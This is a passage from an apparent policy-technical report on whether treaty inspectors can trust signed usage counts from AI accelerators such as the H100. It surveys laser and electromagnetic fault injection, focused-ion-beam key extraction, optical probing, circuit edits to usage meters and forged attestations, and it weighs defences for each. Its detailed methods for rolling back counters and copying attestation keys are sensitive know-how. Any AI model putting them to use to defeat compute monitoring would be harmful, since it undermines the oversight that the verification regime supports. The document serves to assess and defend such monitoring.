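The cost of equipment would hardly deter a state, since 10,000 sets of parts at $42 each would cost $420,000. Handling the accelerators would be a larger obstacle. The attacker would have to uncrate each one, solder wires to its circuit board or move the chip to a specially built board, and then return the accelerator looking untouched. He could avoid much of this work if one early success yielded the attestation key, because he would not need to glitch that chip again. Before relying on signed counts, a treaty body could reduce the uncertainty by following Raspberry Pi's example and paying outside laboratories to attack sample accelerators.

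## Laser fault injection

A laser pulse disturbs only the circuits it strikes, whereas a voltage glitch reaches every circuit on the same supply. *SoK* (2025), a survey of fault injection, traces the method to 2002, when researchers caused random faults with a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer. Laboratories now focus infrared light to a spot about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. The light must reach the silicon, so attackers have to cut into a microcontroller's package. On an AI accelerator, they may only need to remove the cooler.

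### How light changes a stored bit

A photon (a particle of light) absorbed by silicon frees an electron and leaves behind a positively charged gap called a hole. Normally the two soon recombine. But a transistor contains junctions between two kinds of silicon, and a junction that is holding back a voltage has a strong electric field across it. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) explains that this field drives the electron one way and the hole the other. This causes a brief current where the circuit should have none.

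A small current is enough because a chip represents a bit with very little charge. For example, a point in a circuit with a capacitance of one femtofarad, at 0.8 volts, holds:

charge = capacitance × voltage = 0.8 femtocoulombs ≈ 5,000 electrons

If the light moves charge faster than the surrounding transistors can replace it, the voltage at that point crosses the threshold between 0 and 1. In ordinary logic the correct value returns when the pulse ends, so the error matters only if a register captures it first. In static memory (SRAM), each cell is a loop of two circuits that maintain each other's output. Once the error has passed through both circuits, the wrong value is stable and remains after the pulse ends.

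This gives an attacker a quick way to lower a count. Suppose the diverted chip ran for 64 hidden hours, so that its meter reads 1,268 instead of 1,204. In binary, the two numbers are:

1,268 = 10011110100
1,204 = 10010110100

If a usage meter stores its hour count in SRAM, a laser pulse that cleared the bit worth 64 would remove 64 hours at once, while a voltage glitch would have to suppress 64 separate increments. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) confirms that lasers can flip single bits in SRAM. Hiding 60 hours would require clearing one bit and setting another. A second copy of the count, or a check code stored with it, would require further changes.

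Flash memory responds differently. The same paper describes faults that turn zeros into ones while a microcontroller reads its flash, without altering the stored data. If a count is stored in plain binary, such a fault could only increase the value read.

### Through the back of the die

Metal wiring covers the front of a die and blocks most light. The back is usually bare silicon, which lets some infrared through. Freeing an electron in silicon takes about 1.12 electronvolts. A photon's energy in electronvolts is about 1.24 divided by its wavelength in micrometres, so a single photon needs a wavelength below about 1.1 micrometres to free an electron. Silicon absorbs visible light close to the back surface, far from the transistors on the other side. Infrared just below the 1.1 micrometre limit penetrates much further and still frees some electrons near the transistors.

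Chip makers already use this window to find faults in their own products. According to *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), failure-analysis laboratories around the world have the necessary infrared microscopes.

An attacker may also thin the die, since a thinner back absorbs less of the beam (*ATPG-Guided Fault Injection Attacks on Logic Locking*, 2020). If silicon absorbed half the light every 300 micrometres, a die 775 micrometres thick would pass 17% of it and one thinned to 100 micrometres would pass 79%. An attacker who fears that an inspector will measure the die can instead use a stronger laser to make up for some of the loss.

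The laser's precision also helps it avoid detection. The extra current in a few transistors hardly affects the chip's supply, so a voltage sensor elsewhere may not detect it. IOActive considers it clear that a focused laser should bypass the RP2350's four glitch detectors. *Black-box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory* (Hériveaux, 2020) targets a Microchip memory chip that guarded a bitcoin wallet's key. The chip likewise had no countermeasures against lasers, though it had voltage sensors, an internal clock and a metal shield over the front.

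### Two laser attacks on the RP2350

Kévin Courdesses, an independent researcher, won one of the prizes in Raspberry Pi's contest by using a laser to bypass the RP2350's signature check. According to Raspberry Pi, a single fault made the chip hash other data controlled by the attacker instead of the firmware it had loaded. If that data was genuine signed firmware, the check passed and the chip ran the attacker's unsigned code.

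A fault like this could do more harm in a chip that attests to its firmware. If the chip took its firmware measurement from the same calculation, the signed report would list approved firmware while different code supplied the usage count. A designer could guard against this by taking a separate measurement of the firmware just before it runs.

Courdesses built the laser system himself. Hackaday's *All the Attacks on the RP2350* (2025) reports that he based it on the OpenFlexure Delta Stage, a 3D-printable microscope stage. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts low-budget laser systems like his at under €1,000, which presumably excludes months of skilled work. He ground away part of the package to reach the back of the die. Muench and colleagues warn that such preparation is irreversible and may destroy the chip.

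Raspberry Pi paid him the full $20,000 and admitted that it had overestimated the cost and complexity of laser attacks. It had no fix at first, but in July 2025 it released a revised chip, the A4, with new start-up code that fixed the flaw and added other defences (Raspberry Pi, *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*). The company stopped making the old version and withdrew its remaining stock. But owners of older chips can't install the fix, because the start-up code is part of the silicon. The company had already sold more than half a million of its own boards with the RP2350. A treaty body that discovered such a flaw in accelerators already in service would have the same problem with much more expensive hardware.

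A year later, Plin reported a laser attack on the A4 that used a different weakness. Owners can permanently disable the chip's debugging port, which gives outside equipment control of the processor. The chip stores this setting in eight antifuse copies and applies it if at least three are intact, but a single register can override it while the chip is running. Plin's laser changed that register without altering the stored setting. With the glitch detectors at their highest sensitivity, he regained debugging access in as little as five seconds, then read a 128-bit test secret. Usage meters that record hours in fuses could fail in the same way if the circuit that acts on the fuses is less well protected than the fuses themselves.

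Plin's equipment cost about $250,000, and he had to damage the package to reach the die. Much of the effort went into finding where to aim the laser. He photographed the faint infrared light that transistors give off when they switch, and compared images of the chip doing slightly different things. He made five comparisons, each taking about 11 hours, which narrowed the main laser scan to about 0.006% of the chip's logic area.

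An attacker would want to calibrate the laser on a practice chip first. But Plin calibrated the laser and attacked on the same chip, so his experiment does not show how well the calibration transfers to another. Small differences in manufacture, thinning or alignment could force an attacker to repeat some of the search on the target chip, where he may no longer be able to run test programs.

### What changes on an AI accelerator

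Microcontroller packages usually have plastic or metal behind the die. Large processors use flip-chip mounting, in which the die lies face down on its connections with its back towards the cooler. Hackaday's *Laser Fault Injection On The Cheap* (2024) notes that an attacker would mill this type of package from the top. High-power GPUs often need no milling, because only a layer of thermal material separates the silicon from the cooler. Gu and colleagues warn that opening and probing an accelerator would probably destroy it. Their warning therefore applies less to laser attacks, which also do not need to touch the wiring.

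The attacker has to remove the cooler to use the laser, and an accelerator that draws hundreds of watts would soon overheat without it. The attack would be more practical at start-up, when the root of trust is checking firmware and most of the chip is idle. Afterwards, the attacker would have to refit the cooler and replace the thermal material without leaving signs an inspector could recognise.

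Finding the target would be harder on an H100 than on the RP2350 that Plin attacked. The RP2350 has 1.37 square millimetres of logic, while the H100's whole die measures 814 square millimetres, roughly 600 times as much. But most of that area is irrelevant to the attack, and a laboratory can search for the root of trust on chips it is free to break. For a state, the larger die would probably lengthen the attack's development more than it would make each chip harder to attack.

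Transistor size is a more serious obstacle. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, an average of 98 per square micrometre. *LASER Fault Injection (lFI) Equipment*, a description of the laser bench at the Spanish university UC3M, lists a spot about 1.3 micrometres wide at the finest setting. That spot covers about 1.3 square micrometres, or about 130 transistors, which is enough for several stored bits. The wavelength of infrared light limits how much smaller the spot can get, although lenses in direct contact with the silicon can shrink it further.

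A laser spot covering 130 transistors may be too imprecise to clear exactly one digit of a count. Disrupting a security check may not require that precision, since several different errors could have the same useful effect for the attacker. Smaller transistors also hold less charge, so it takes less light to upset them.

Published experiments do not yet show whether lasers can change chosen bits in the latest chips. Plin cites evidence that they can in a 40-nanometre circuit, and the RP2350 also uses a 40-nanometre process. *TRANSPOSE* (2024) cites a peer-reviewed workshop study from 2018 that analysed laser faults at 28 nanometres. *AFIA* (2022) aimed a laser at key registers in a Kintex-7, a 28-nanometre reprogrammable chip much larger than a microcontroller. The H100 uses a process in the 5-nanometre family, several generations later. Process names no longer correspond to any one dimension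 on the chip, but the H100's transistors are far more densely packed.

Evidence about larger processors is also limited. Joy and colleagues found that optical attacks have been uncommon against trusted execution environments, the protected areas where processors handle secrets. Researchers may have found voltage glitches cheaper, so the rarity of optical attacks doesn't show that these processors resist lasers.

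The arrangement of dies in the package could help or hinder an attacker. On the H100, the memory stacks sit beside the GPU and don't cover its back. Some accelerators, such as AMD's MI300 series, stack computing dies on top of other dies. If the root of trust were in a lower die, light from above would have to pass through another die's transistors and metal wiring to reach it.

A usage meter might also give attackers an easier target. Chip makers generally do not offer embedded flash memory on the most advanced processes, so a meter that stores its count in flash would probably need a separate chip or die made with older technology. An attacker could then target that component, which would be much closer to those in the published experiments, instead of the accelerator's small transistors. The connection between the two parts would also need protection.

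### Power wiring on the back of the die

Chip makers have started to move power wiring to the back of the transistors, which frees space for signals on the front. Intel does this in its 18A process, and TSMC has planned it for its A16 process. Lasers can currently reach the transistors through the back of the chip because it has no metal obstacle or reflective coating, according to *ATPG-Guided Fault Injection Attacks on Logic Locking*. Power wiring there would put the transistors between two sets of metal layers, leaving a laser no clear path from either side.

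This should make laser attacks much harder, but that is an inference from the chip's structure and needs testing on real chips. Some light may pass through gaps in the wiring or scatter around it, and an attacker with a focused ion beam might remove nonessential metal. Chip makers will also lose their own view of the transistors, so they have a strong reason to develop other ways of looking inside. An agreement could not rely on this obstacle for the H100, which has its power wiring on the front.

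### Electromagnetic pulses

Electromagnetic fault injection falls between voltage glitching and laser attacks. The attacker sends a high-voltage pulse through a small coil placed above the chip, and the changing magnetic field induces brief voltages in the chip's wiring. Joy and colleagues rate it the least invasive of the hardware methods they survey, because the attacker doesn't have to touch the chip or remove components from the board. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) notes that it is less precise than a laser.

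Electromagnetic fault injection can be precise enough to miss glitch detectors, as Hextree's attack on the RP2350 showed. According to Muench and colleagues, these detectors measure only at particular places on the chip. A paper listed by the International Association for Cryptologic Research describes an open-source design for the equipment that costs less than $50 in parts (IACR, 2023). The paper's measurements showed that voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses produce similar disturbances inside a chip, so the timing defences from the previous section remain relevant.

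On an accelerator, electromagnetic fault injection loses part of its advantage over laser fault injection. A thick copper cooler would weaken the pulse and keep the coil away from the silicon, so the attacker would probably have to remove the cooler, as for a laser attack. The coil still does not require a thinned die or fine optics, but it disturbs a larger area than a laser does.

### Defences against light

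Smart card makers already build in light sensors, which raise an alarm when light creates a current in them. Each sensor protects only its surroundings, so a large area needs many of them. With one sensor per 100-by-100-micrometre square, a one-square-millimetre root of trust would need 100 sensors, and the whole H100 die would need more than 81,000. It therefore makes sense to protect only the parts that guard the keys and the usage count, along with the circuits that connect them. Even a narrow gap in coverage could matter, because the two sites Plin needed were less than two micrometres apart.

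Duplicated logic resists laser faults better when the copies are far apart, because a single pulse can upset two neighbouring copies but not two on opposite sides of a die. The bench in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* has two independent laser spots, but both pass through the same lens, whose view at high magnification covers only a small part of a large die. An accelerator has room to place copies several millimetres apart, and an attacker would then need two sets of optics above one chip to hit both.

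Copies that the chip checks one after the other offer less protection, because a fast laser can strike twice. Hériveaux (2021), in *Defeating A Secure Element With Multiple Laser Faults Injections*, needed two faults to defeat the successor of the Microchip memory, without inside knowledge of its design. Abdellatif and Hériveaux, in *DeepCover DS28C36*, also used double laser faults, against the protected storage of an Analog Devices authentication chip. Both targets were commercial security products, so specialists have already shown that they can inject a second fault when an attack needs one.

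Designers can also choose how a chip interprets register values so that common laser-induced errors do less harm. In Plin's tests, pulses set the bits he needed at only two small sites, but they cleared bits over a much wider area and often cleared the whole register. A chip that treats an all-zero register as a refusal is therefore safer than one that treats it as permission. *TRANSPOSE* proposes a related method for the circuits that step a chip through a sequence of states. The method considers the positions of the stored bits when assigning codes to the states, which is meant to make the circuits more resistant to laser faults. Plin recommends extending redundancy from the stored setting to the register that enforces it. Firmware that watches for changes is a weaker remedy, because he could restart the chip in a recovery mode where that firmware never ran.

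An opaque or scattering layer on the back of the die would stop the laser light before it reached any circuit, but for accelerators this is still only a proposal. The layer would have to conduct heat extremely well, which favours metal, and survive years of heating and cooling. An attacker could grind it away, so on its own it would serve mainly as tamper evidence. The chip could also monitor the layer electrically or optically and stop signing if it had changed, but the monitoring circuit would then need protection from faults too.

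Most of these defences also need power, and a chip in a crate has none. Grandamme, Bossuet and Dutertre, in *Laser Fault Injection on power off devices*, caused faults in the flash memory of unpowered devices and used them to work out how the memory arranges its data. Without power, light sensors can't raise an alarm and glitch detectors have nothing to measure. A chip could still detect the damage at its next start by comparing the count with separate copies or with a row of fuses, unless the attacker had altered those too. A battery could keep a few light sensors running in transit, but O'Gara and colleagues associate batteries with false alarms.

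## Decapsulation, microprobing and circuit editing

A laser pulse disturbs a circuit for an instant. A laboratory that works directly on the die can also read secrets from the chip's memory, observe secrets while the chip uses them, or permanently alter the circuits and the stored count. Reading the memory directly usually destroys the chip, but observing secrets requires a chip that still runs, and an altered chip is useful only if it keeps running normally.

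Invasive attacks usually begin with decapsulation. On a typical microcontroller, dissolving the top of the package exposes the front of the die, where the wiring is, and the chip often still works. On an AI accelerator the wiring faces down into the package, so a laboratory would have to detach the die to reach it from the front, and the accelerator would almost certainly never run again. Attackers can therefore use front-side methods only on accelerators they are willing to destroy, and must work through the back of the die on any they need to keep working.

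### Reading the memory of a dead chip

In Raspberry Pi's contest, IOActive used a focused ion beam (FIB) to attack the RP2350's antifuse memory. Each cell contains an insulating layer so thin that a high voltage can rupture it. The rupture lets current through, which changes the stored bit from 0 to 1, but it is too small for a scanning electron microscope to show. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor et al., 2025) quotes the memory's supplier, Synopsys, as claiming that its contents are "virtually impossible to detect" by physical attack. An attacker could cut slices from the memory and examine them with a transmission electron microscope, which has much finer resolution. But one laboratory quoted just over $3,000 per sample, and the paper's estimate for a 256-bit key is more than half a million dollars.

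IOActive found a way to read many cells from one focused ion beam image. The beam's positive charge builds up on the exposed contact of an intact cell but leaks away through a ruptured one, so the two kinds of cell appear as dark and bright spots.

The team read one of the memory's 24 identical 4,096-bit blocks in about an hour, excluding most of the preparation. But two cells share each contact, which looks bright if either cell holds a 1, so the team recovered 2,048 combined bits rather than the original 4,096. For example, paired rows containing 1010 and 0110 appear as 1110. The team could check the result because it had written most of the contents itself as test patterns.

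If the cells paired with a key are blank, the combined bits in the image are the key itself. The team expects this to be common in real products. Its white paper, *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025), suggests that even when both rows hold data, an attacker may be able to try all the remaining possibilities. That looks optimistic for two random 128-bit keys stored opposite each other. About a quarter of the contacts would show that both bits are 0, leaving roughly 96 uncertain bits in each key. No computer could search that many combinations unless other stored data narrowed them down.

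The white paper estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the method on test chips, then one to two days for each target. A FIB costs several hundred thousand dollars, but the University of Washington rents one to commercial users for $200 an hour, plus $165 an hour for staff. At those rates, five hours would cost $1,825.

The attack destroys the chip, because the team ground away the wiring above the memory and had no reason to preserve the rest. Active shields, monitored wires laid over sensitive circuits, offer little protection because the attacker removes them while the chip is unpowered and cannot react. Zonenberg and colleagues suggest storing the opposite of each key bit in its partner cell, so that every contact looks bright. They expect an attacker could defeat this by disabling one of the two rows with the FIB, but have not tried it.

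Ordinary fuses are easier to read than antifuses. An optical microscope can show which fuses a laser has cut. According to Zonenberg and colleagues, an electron microscope can distinguish intact fuses from electrically blown ones once a laboratory has removed the layers above them. If the H100's identity key is stored in ordinary fuses, reading it may not require a method as novel as IOActive's. If the key is stored in antifuses, the RP2350 result is only indirect evidence that it can be read. In *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025), IOActive expects its method to work widely but says it has not tested other suppliers' memories or other manufacturing processes.

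The firm also considers the added risk small for products that give each device its own secret. This is reasonable for consumer goods, where one device's secret is rarely worth a day of laboratory work. The work may be worthwhile for a state that wants to forge a usage record, because it wants the secret of a particular declared chip, although it would then have the secret without a working chip to go with it.

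### Observing secrets in use

To microprobe an internal wire on a finely wired chip, an attacker must first expose the wire with a focused ion beam (FIB) and deposit a metal contact on it for the needle (*A Survey and Perspective on Artificial Intelligence for Security-Aware Electronic Design Automation*, 2022). In their 2012 talk *Low Cost Chip Microprobing*, Dexter and Nohl priced a basic probing station at about €2,400, most of it for an old optical microscope. Such a station is enough for chips with large features, but chips with smaller features still require a FIB.

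The number of needles limits an attacker more than their price does. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (Krachenfels, Ganji et al., 2020) reports that the most advanced commercial probing station had eight. If a chip moved a 256-bit key over 256 separate wires, an attacker with eight needles would have to place them 32 times and could break something each time. He would do better to probe a narrow connection that carries the key a few bits at a time. Designers can make this harder by masking, which splits each secret bit into random shares that reveal nothing unless the attacker captures all of them.

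On an accelerator, probe needles would have to reach the wiring from the back of the die, where a shield over the front would not block them. *Backside contacting of individual signals in multilayer ICs for chip forensics*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, developed a process intended to reach one of a chip's lowest wires this way.

Optical probing needs no contact with the chip. Infrared light enters through the back of the die, and its reflection changes slightly with the electrical state of the transistors it passes. In *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing* (2017), Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues used this technique on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that its owner configures by loading a circuit design. The FPGA loads the design in encrypted form and decrypts it internally, and the researchers captured the decrypted design without the key. *The Unpatchable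 Silicon* (2021) identifies the target as a 28-nanometre Xilinx Kintex-7. The chip needed no preparation, and the work took less than ten working days.

This form of optical probing has to observe the same operation many times, so a chip can resist it by limiting how often it restarts. Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues got around that defence on a newer 20-nanometre Xilinx FPGA by reading the key while the chip was off (*Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, 2018). The key was in battery-backed SRAM, which manufacturers consider more secure than fuses because the chip can erase it when it detects tampering.

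An infrared laser scanned the memory, warming one spot at a time. Warming part of a transistor generates a tiny voltage, which can make the memory cell draw slightly more current. Which spots have this effect depends on whether the cell holds a 0 or a 1, so a map of the current revealed all 256 bits in a single measurement. Developing the attack took less than seven hours. The chip's defences had no power, and the attack left the package intact.

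A usage meter in a crate might use the same type of memory. Lohrke and colleagues proposed a cheap protective circuit that works while the main chip is off, and a prototype blocked their attack. Ordinary light sensors would not help even if they had power, because the laser's wavelength is too long to create a current in them.

Krachenfels and colleagues used a laser to read a chip's registers in what they call snapshots. They varied the supply voltage slightly at a known frequency, and only transistors that were switched on modulated the reflected light at that frequency. On a 60-nanometre FPGA, they recovered full keys despite masking, because a snapshot captures all the shares together. They estimated that if the attacker knew where the registers were, renting the equipment would cost $325 for a design with three shares and $540 for one with five. Without that knowledge, renting it to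 attack even a design with two shares would cost about $7,200.

The register must hold its value while the laser scans it, which took about a minute for each group of 16 registers. If the clock comes from outside the chip, the attacker can stop it. If the chip generates its own clock, the attacker may have to cut the clock wire with a FIB and supply a replacement signal through a needle, which makes the attack invasive. But some cryptographic circuits leave the key in a register after using it, which gives the attacker time to scan it. A chip that signs usage reports should therefore erase its working copy of the key immediately after use.

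| Experiment | Chip and process | What the researchers obtained | Condition of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonenberg and colleagues | RP2350, 40 nm | Antifuse bits, combined in pairs | Destroyed |
| Krachenfels and colleagues | FPGA, 60 nm | Keys held in registers | Package opened, still working |
| Tajik and colleagues | FPGA, 28 nm | Decrypted design | Unopened, still working |
| Lohrke and colleagues | FPGA, 20 nm | Key held in battery-backed SRAM | Unopened, still working |

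### How the storage of the key changes the attack

An attacker can read an unencrypted key from fuses even after the chip is dead, so the attack has no time limit. Zonenberg and colleagues recommend encrypting stored secrets with a circuit built from ordinary logic. Memory is easy to spot on a die because of its regular pattern, but the attacker would have to find and understand the encryption circuit among millions of similar-looking gates. The circuit needs its own key, however, and if the designer builds the same key into every chip, a laboratory that works it out once has a class break and can decrypt the fuses of all of them.

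A physically unclonable function (PUF) can give each chip a different key for encrypting the secret key stored in its fuses. One type uses the random values that SRAM cells take at power-on. The cells do not hold these values while the chip is off, so imaging the fuses of an unpowered chip reveals only the encrypted key. An attacker has to keep the chip running and capture either the PUF's output or the decrypted key.

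That is harder, though optical methods make it feasible. The first published optical probing attack targeted a PUF-based key generator that researchers had built as a test case on a 60-nanometre FPGA. Lohrke and colleagues warn that their thermal method also threatens SRAM PUFs. O'Gara and colleagues note that an SRAM PUF does not protect the rest of the chip from tampering, unlike an enclosure whose physical properties determine the key.

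Even a key that the chip never stores has to exist in readable form when the chip uses it. The H100 derives its attestation key again at every full reset, so an attacker could try to capture the key from a running chip. He could also destroy the chip to read the fused secret and then calculate the attestation key, if the secret is unencrypted and he knows how the chip derives the key from it. He can check the result against the public key in the chip's certificate to find out whether he read every bit correctly.

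Finding a key on a running chip normally takes a lot of reverse engineering. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* shows that software can do much of it. The researchers loaded chips with known keys, took laser images and trained neural networks to recognise each bit. Without being given the keys' locations, the networks could then read keys that were not in the training data, on chips made with 20-, 60- and 180-nanometre processes. At a rental price of about $300 an hour, collecting the images would cost an estimated $509 for the 20-nanometre chip and about $52,000 for a microcontroller whose memory also held a lot of unrelated data.

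This training requires a practice chip that accepts keys of the attacker's choice. The researchers acknowledge that this requirement prevents the approach from extracting keys from one-time-programmable memory, so it would not work directly on the H100's fused identity key.

### Altering the circuit or the count

Chip makers use focused ion beams to cut and reconnect wires in prototypes, so they can test a correction before paying to manufacture it. An attacker could cut the wire that signals each passing hour to the usage meter in the same way. The meter would stop while the rest of the chip worked normally, so a single edit would hide any number of hours of use.

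An inspector could catch this crude version by running the chip for an hour or two and checking that the count rises. To pass that check, the attacker would need to be able to switch the meter off and on, for example by connecting part of it to an unused pin. That takes more cuts and connections, each of which could ruin the chip. Krachenfels and colleagues describe circuit editing with a FIB as invasive but feasible in practice. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) puts the instrument's precision at about 2.5 nanometres but warns that preparing the chip may destroy it. A laboratory could accept that risk to steal one key, but the risk is a much more serious problem if thousands of edited accelerators have to return to service.

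An attacker who lets the meter run has to lower the stored count afterwards, and his options depend on the type of memory.

Battery-backed SRAM is the easiest to change. Flash takes more work because the attacker has to erase the cells and write the old count back, either through needles or by taking over the memory's control circuit. A designer could detect an invented count by storing a cryptographic check value beside it, but the attacker can still record the count of 1,204 and its check value at departure, then restore both before arrival. Preventing this in either type of memory requires a second record that nobody can turn back.

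A fuse counter could provide that record. But if it burns one fuse per day of running, the attacker has to reverse only two to hide the sixty hours. If the fuses are thin metal links, he could in principle use a FIB to lay new metal across the gaps. The abstract of a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference (CCC, 2013), lists resetting fuses among the attacks possible through the back of a die, though it doesn't specify the chips or the type of fuse.

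Antifuses are better suited to counting because an attacker could reverse one only by rebuilding an insulating layer, perhaps a nanometre thick, inside a finished transistor. Damage also tends to raise the count. When IOActive tried one ion-based method of removing material, every antifuse on the sample changed to 1, which would set a counter to its highest possible value.

The attacker can still bypass an antifuse counter by cutting the connection to a burned cell, which makes the chip read it as unburned. In a memory like the RP2350's, the cut would affect both cells that share the contact, which might leave a suspicious gap in the row. Altering the circuit that reads the whole row would probably be simpler, because one edit there could hide any number of burned cells.

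### Whether smaller transistors protect accelerators

None of these experiments used a chip made with a process smaller than 20 nanometres, and the H100 belongs to the 5-nanometre family. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) argues that optical probing will struggle at 7 nanometres and below. The smallest detail that a microscope can separate is roughly:

resolution = 0.61 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

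With infrared light at 1,064 nanometres and a lens pressed against the silicon, giving a numerical aperture of about 3, the optical resolution is about 216 nanometres. A spot that wide would cover three or four transistors at the H100's average density, and more in densely packed memory, so the signals from neighbouring transistors would blur together.

Crowding also limits probing needles and focused ion beams (FIBs). A FIB's beam is narrow, but the hole it makes has to be wide enough to reach the target without damaging the wires and transistors around it. Extra metal layers and advanced packaging make this harder. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* found that invasive fault attacks had worked on simpler chips but had been of limited use against phone processors, at least in published research. Accelerators are larger and more complex than phone processors.

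To read a key, an attacker needs only an image in which 0 and 1 look different, even if it doesn't show individual transistors. Tajik and colleagues attacked a 28-nanometre chip with a resolution of about 1,000 nanometres and called it a myth that small technology protects chips.

The memory that holds a key may also have much larger features than the rest of the chip. In the experiments with neural networks, the key memory on the 20-nanometre FPGA had larger cells than the SRAM of the 180-nanometre microcontroller, whose cells measured 2.5 by 1.9 micrometres. An antifuse cell on the RP2350 covers about 0.25 square micrometres, roughly the area of 25 average H100 transistors. Antifuse cells have to withstand high programming voltages, so they probably shrink more slowly than ordinary logic. The number of metal layers makes little difference to optical methods, which work through the back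 of the chip, or to a laboratory that grinds the layers away.

The tools improve too, because manufacturers have to find out why their newest chips fail. Campbell, of Sandia National Laboratories, describes how chips with six or more layers and the spread of flip-chip packaging led to tools that work through the back of the die, including FIBs for editing circuits. Boit, Schlangen and colleagues (2008), including an Nvidia employee, presented a later technique for such edits. Krachenfels and colleagues report that failure analysts have used optical probing on chips down to 10 nanometres and can use visible light to see finer detail.

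Still, a manufacturer's failure analysts have advantages that a foreign laboratory may lack. They have the chip's layout and the newest instruments, they can load test programs, and they can try again on another sample if an edit fails. A state whose factories make 28-nanometre chips will have the tools to inspect those chips, but may not have the tools needed for a 5-nanometre accelerator.

A chip's complexity probably protects a usage meter's logic more than it protects a stored key. An attacker who wants to alter the meter has to find a few wires in a dense, unfamiliar circuit and change them without harming the accelerator, whereas an unencrypted key sits in a regular block of memory and can be read from a chip that is destroyed in the process. A designer could make the key harder to extract by encrypting it under a value from a physically unclonable function (PUF), because the attacker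 would then need a running accelerator to recover the key as well.

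## Forged attestations and stolen keys

A laboratory that has read the key out of a destroyed accelerator can sign usage reports on an ordinary computer. The signatures will be valid, so an inspector has to rely on other checks. Which of those checks still work depends on how the attacker produced the report.

### Four forgeries

Suppose an inspector receives a correctly signed but misleading report of 1,204 hours. The genuine chip may have signed a false count because someone suppressed its meter or changed the stored number. Someone may have copied the chip's key and signed the report elsewhere. The report may be genuine but come from a different chip. Or someone may have used a key stolen from the manufacturer to certify a chip that doesn't exist.

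| Forgery | Check that fails | Check that still works |
|---|---|---|
| The genuine chip signs a false count | The count | The chip's identity, and any independent measure of its use |
| A copied key signs outside its chip | The signature and the firmware measurement | A test of the physical chip |
| A genuine report stands in for another chip's | The random number, which the other chip signs on request | The identity field, if the inspector knows which chip to expect |
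| A stolen manufacturer key certifies an invented chip | The certificate chain | The register, if it lists each chip's own public key |

A forger with a copied key can fill in every field of the attestation. He can name approved firmware even if no firmware ran, so the list of approved versions gives no protection.

The identity field shows when a report comes from the wrong chip, except when the crate holds a dummy and the declared chip answers from a hidden site. That report has the right identity and a true count, so only a test of the object in the crate would reveal the dummy.

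Invented chip identities are most useful to an attacker when inspectors first fill the register, because there are no earlier entries to check them against. A state that has bought 1,000 accelerators could register 1,000 invented identities and send the real chips to an undeclared site. A remote inspector would see 1,000 idle accelerators, but an inspector who visited and counted the circuit boards would find none.

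### A key without a chip

Suppose a declared accelerator has run for 1,000 hidden hours, so its meter reads 2,204 instead of 1,204. A laboratory recovers the chip's key, destroying the chip and its record of those hours in the process, and copies the key to a laptop. When an inspector in another country sends a fresh random number, the laptop returns the chip's identity, her number, a count of 1,204 and an approved firmware measurement, all correctly signed. She wrongly concludes that the accelerator is intact and idle in a warehouse.

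If an inspector visits the warehouse, the owner might show her a circuit board with a dead processor and a small hidden computer that holds the key. The board would pass a test that asks only for a signature, so she should also require it to perform a task that needs a working accelerator.

The inspector could set a large computation that starts from her random number, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on AI training. It would therefore finish a task of 6 × 10¹⁶ operations in one minute. A small concealed computer that manages 10¹³ operations a second would need 100 minutes, which is 50 times too long if the inspector allows two minutes. She can check the answer by running the same task on an accelerator she brought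 with her.

The time limit works only if the board is isolated. The random number and the answer are short, so a hidden radio link could pass the task to an accelerator in the next building with a delay of only a fraction of a second. The inspector therefore has to supply the power and the data cable herself and block radio signals. A remote inspector cannot isolate the board, so the owner can run the task on any accelerator he has.

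*SAGE* (2022) aims to show that particular code ran unaltered on a GPU with no hardware root of trust. According to Gu and colleagues, it relies on a protected area inside an Intel processor to check the GPU locally. An inspector in the room could use her own computer for this, so she would not have to trust the owner's processor.

### A working replacement

The timed test shows that the board contains the key and a working accelerator, but the key may have come from a different accelerator. The owner could replace the destroyed accelerator with an unregistered one. He could not simply overwrite the replacement's identity, which Nvidia burned into fuses, so he would have to put the copied key in a concealed component that answers attestation requests, or in altered firmware that ignores the fused key. Such a board could pass both the signature check and the timed test.

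Encrypting the task doesn't solve this. In the H100's confidential mode, the driver and the GPU negotiate a shared secret and use it to derive the keys that encrypt their traffic. The inspector could send her task through such a session and require that the registered key authenticate the session. But the concealed component has that key, so it could set up the session, decrypt the task and pass it to the replacement.

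She needs evidence of identity that the owner did not copy along with the key. A physically unclonable function (PUF) could provide it, since the replacement's random variations would produce a different value from the one on record. But according to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a PUF does not prove that the rest of the chip is as designed unless the PUF's value depends on the entire circuitry.

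Small timing differences between individual GPUs might also reveal that one has been swapped for another. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses them to identify a particular die without special hardware or a manufacturer's key. The method is for customers who rent consumer graphics cards, and a state is a much stronger opponent. An owner who controlled the replacement's firmware could add delays to imitate a slower chip but could not make a slow circuit faster. Inspectors can also look for physical signs of the swap.

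The exchange is expensive because the owner must replace each destroyed accelerator with an unregistered one. An owner who has unregistered accelerators could instead run those in secret and leave the declared ones alone. Replacement is therefore useful mainly for hiding what a declared chip has already done. Copying a key without harming the chip would be far more useful, since the owner could use the original chip while answering remote inspectors from a laptop.

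### What TEE.fail showed

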